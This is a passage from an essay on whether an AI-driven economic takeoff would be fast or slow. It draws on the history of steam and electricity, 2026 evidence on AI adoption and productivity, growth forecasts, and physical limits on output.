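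Labour's share of national income has not fallen much so far in the 2020s, so it gives little sign of such a transition. This does not rule one out, because the share would hardly move while AI was a small part of the economy. A more informative measure would be the proportion of an AI service's cost that goes to workers along the whole supply chain, from chip factories to power stations. If that proportion fell steadily while AI's share of the economy grew, labour would be losing importance the way land did.

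Past automation suggests caution about predicting a fast AI takeoff. Aghion and colleagues note that capital's share of income was roughly constant for most of the twentieth century, even though machines kept taking over human tasks. When machines make some goods cheap, people can spend more on services that still need workers, such as health care. Labour also has far more uses than farmland, so replacing it is a much bigger job than replacing firewood and pasture.

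### Adoption and productivity in 2026

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, review the current evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, which they mostly completed in June 2026. They describe AI capabilities as improving quickly. They cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year, and note that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks. As an example of AI speeding up research, they point to the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

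AI's faster efficiency gains are a reason to expect shorter lags than steam's. Engineers took almost two centuries to make steam engines 15 times as efficient. If AI algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would improve as much in about two and a half years. But firms adopting AI would still have other costs, such as retraining staff and reorganizing work.

AI adoption is also growing fast, but most American firms use it lightly or not at all. Carollo and colleagues find that its effects on employment are small and mixed, with some signs of an effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. They also find a small effect on national productivity. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

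Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who developed the productivity J-curve, attributes more of the recent improvement to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he sees a move from experimentation to practical use, led by a small group of firms that use AI agents to complete tasks in hours that used to take weeks. He also said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend. The Federal Reserve economists have the better case about the national figures so far, because AI cannot have caused an improvement that began before people used it. The firms Brynjolfsson describes may still be a good indication of what will happen as others follow.

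The small effects of AI less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT are weak evidence for a slow takeoff, because steam and electricity also had little effect at first. Galor's theory and the weak-links argument both predict small early effects, even if rapid change comes later.

Forecasts for the next few years therefore vary enormously. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) cites scenarios by Korinek and colleagues in which the economy grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year. It also notes that broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to about 5 per cent. Growth of 15.4 per cent would double output in under five years. Even 5.4 per cent would be a historic acceleration for a rich country if it lasted. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose median answers were consistent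 with the middle scenario, but the public has no special knowledge of how fast firms will adopt AI.

### Where AI differs from steam and electricity

Software is easy to copy, so an AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day. A better steam engine helped only the people who bought one, and many mill owners sensibly waited until their old engine wore out. AI therefore avoids one cause of steam's slow spread, whether industrialization as a whole was sudden or gradual. If many firms are waiting for the same missing ability, releasing it to all of them at once also makes a sudden effect more likely. A simultaneous release does much less for firms that must reorganize before they can benefit, as factories had to with electric motors.

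Railways took decades to build, whereas much of the infrastructure AI needs already exists, since billions of people have phones and internet connections. But AI also depends on data centres, chips and electricity. Carollo and colleagues find that demand for data centres has pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips, and that AI's effects on prices are large enough to raise overall inflation. Existing networks can speed up early adoption, but they don't remove the limits on later growth.

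Physical limits apply to an AI takeoff whether the Industrial Revolution was sudden or gradual. A laboratory can test a new program in minutes, but builders need months or years to put up a power station, and a medical trial has to wait for patients to recover. AI may help people design faster methods, and robots may eventually do much of the building. Until then, slow physical tasks will hold back total output more than they hold back software, so AI's capabilities are more likely to advance much faster than the economy as a whole.

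The largest difference from industrialization is that AI could do AI research, though this has partial precedents. Steam engines drained coal mines, which supplied cheap fuel for more steam engines, and machine tools helped to make better machine tools, but people still had to invent each improvement. Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times faster than ours and complete a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He asks why such minds should need 18 months to double the number of transistors on a chip just because human engineers did. The pace of past progress depended partly on how fast people think, so it need not stay the same if machines do the thinking.

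This argument does not depend on whether historical growth was one continuous acceleration or a series of regimes. If growth accelerated because more people had more ideas, AI systems that do research would add to the supply of ideas. If industrialization began when a new feedback loop formed, automated research could be another. In both cases, the speed of takeoff would depend on how much of the work still needed people or slow experiments, and the dates of the Industrial Revolution are not evidence about that.
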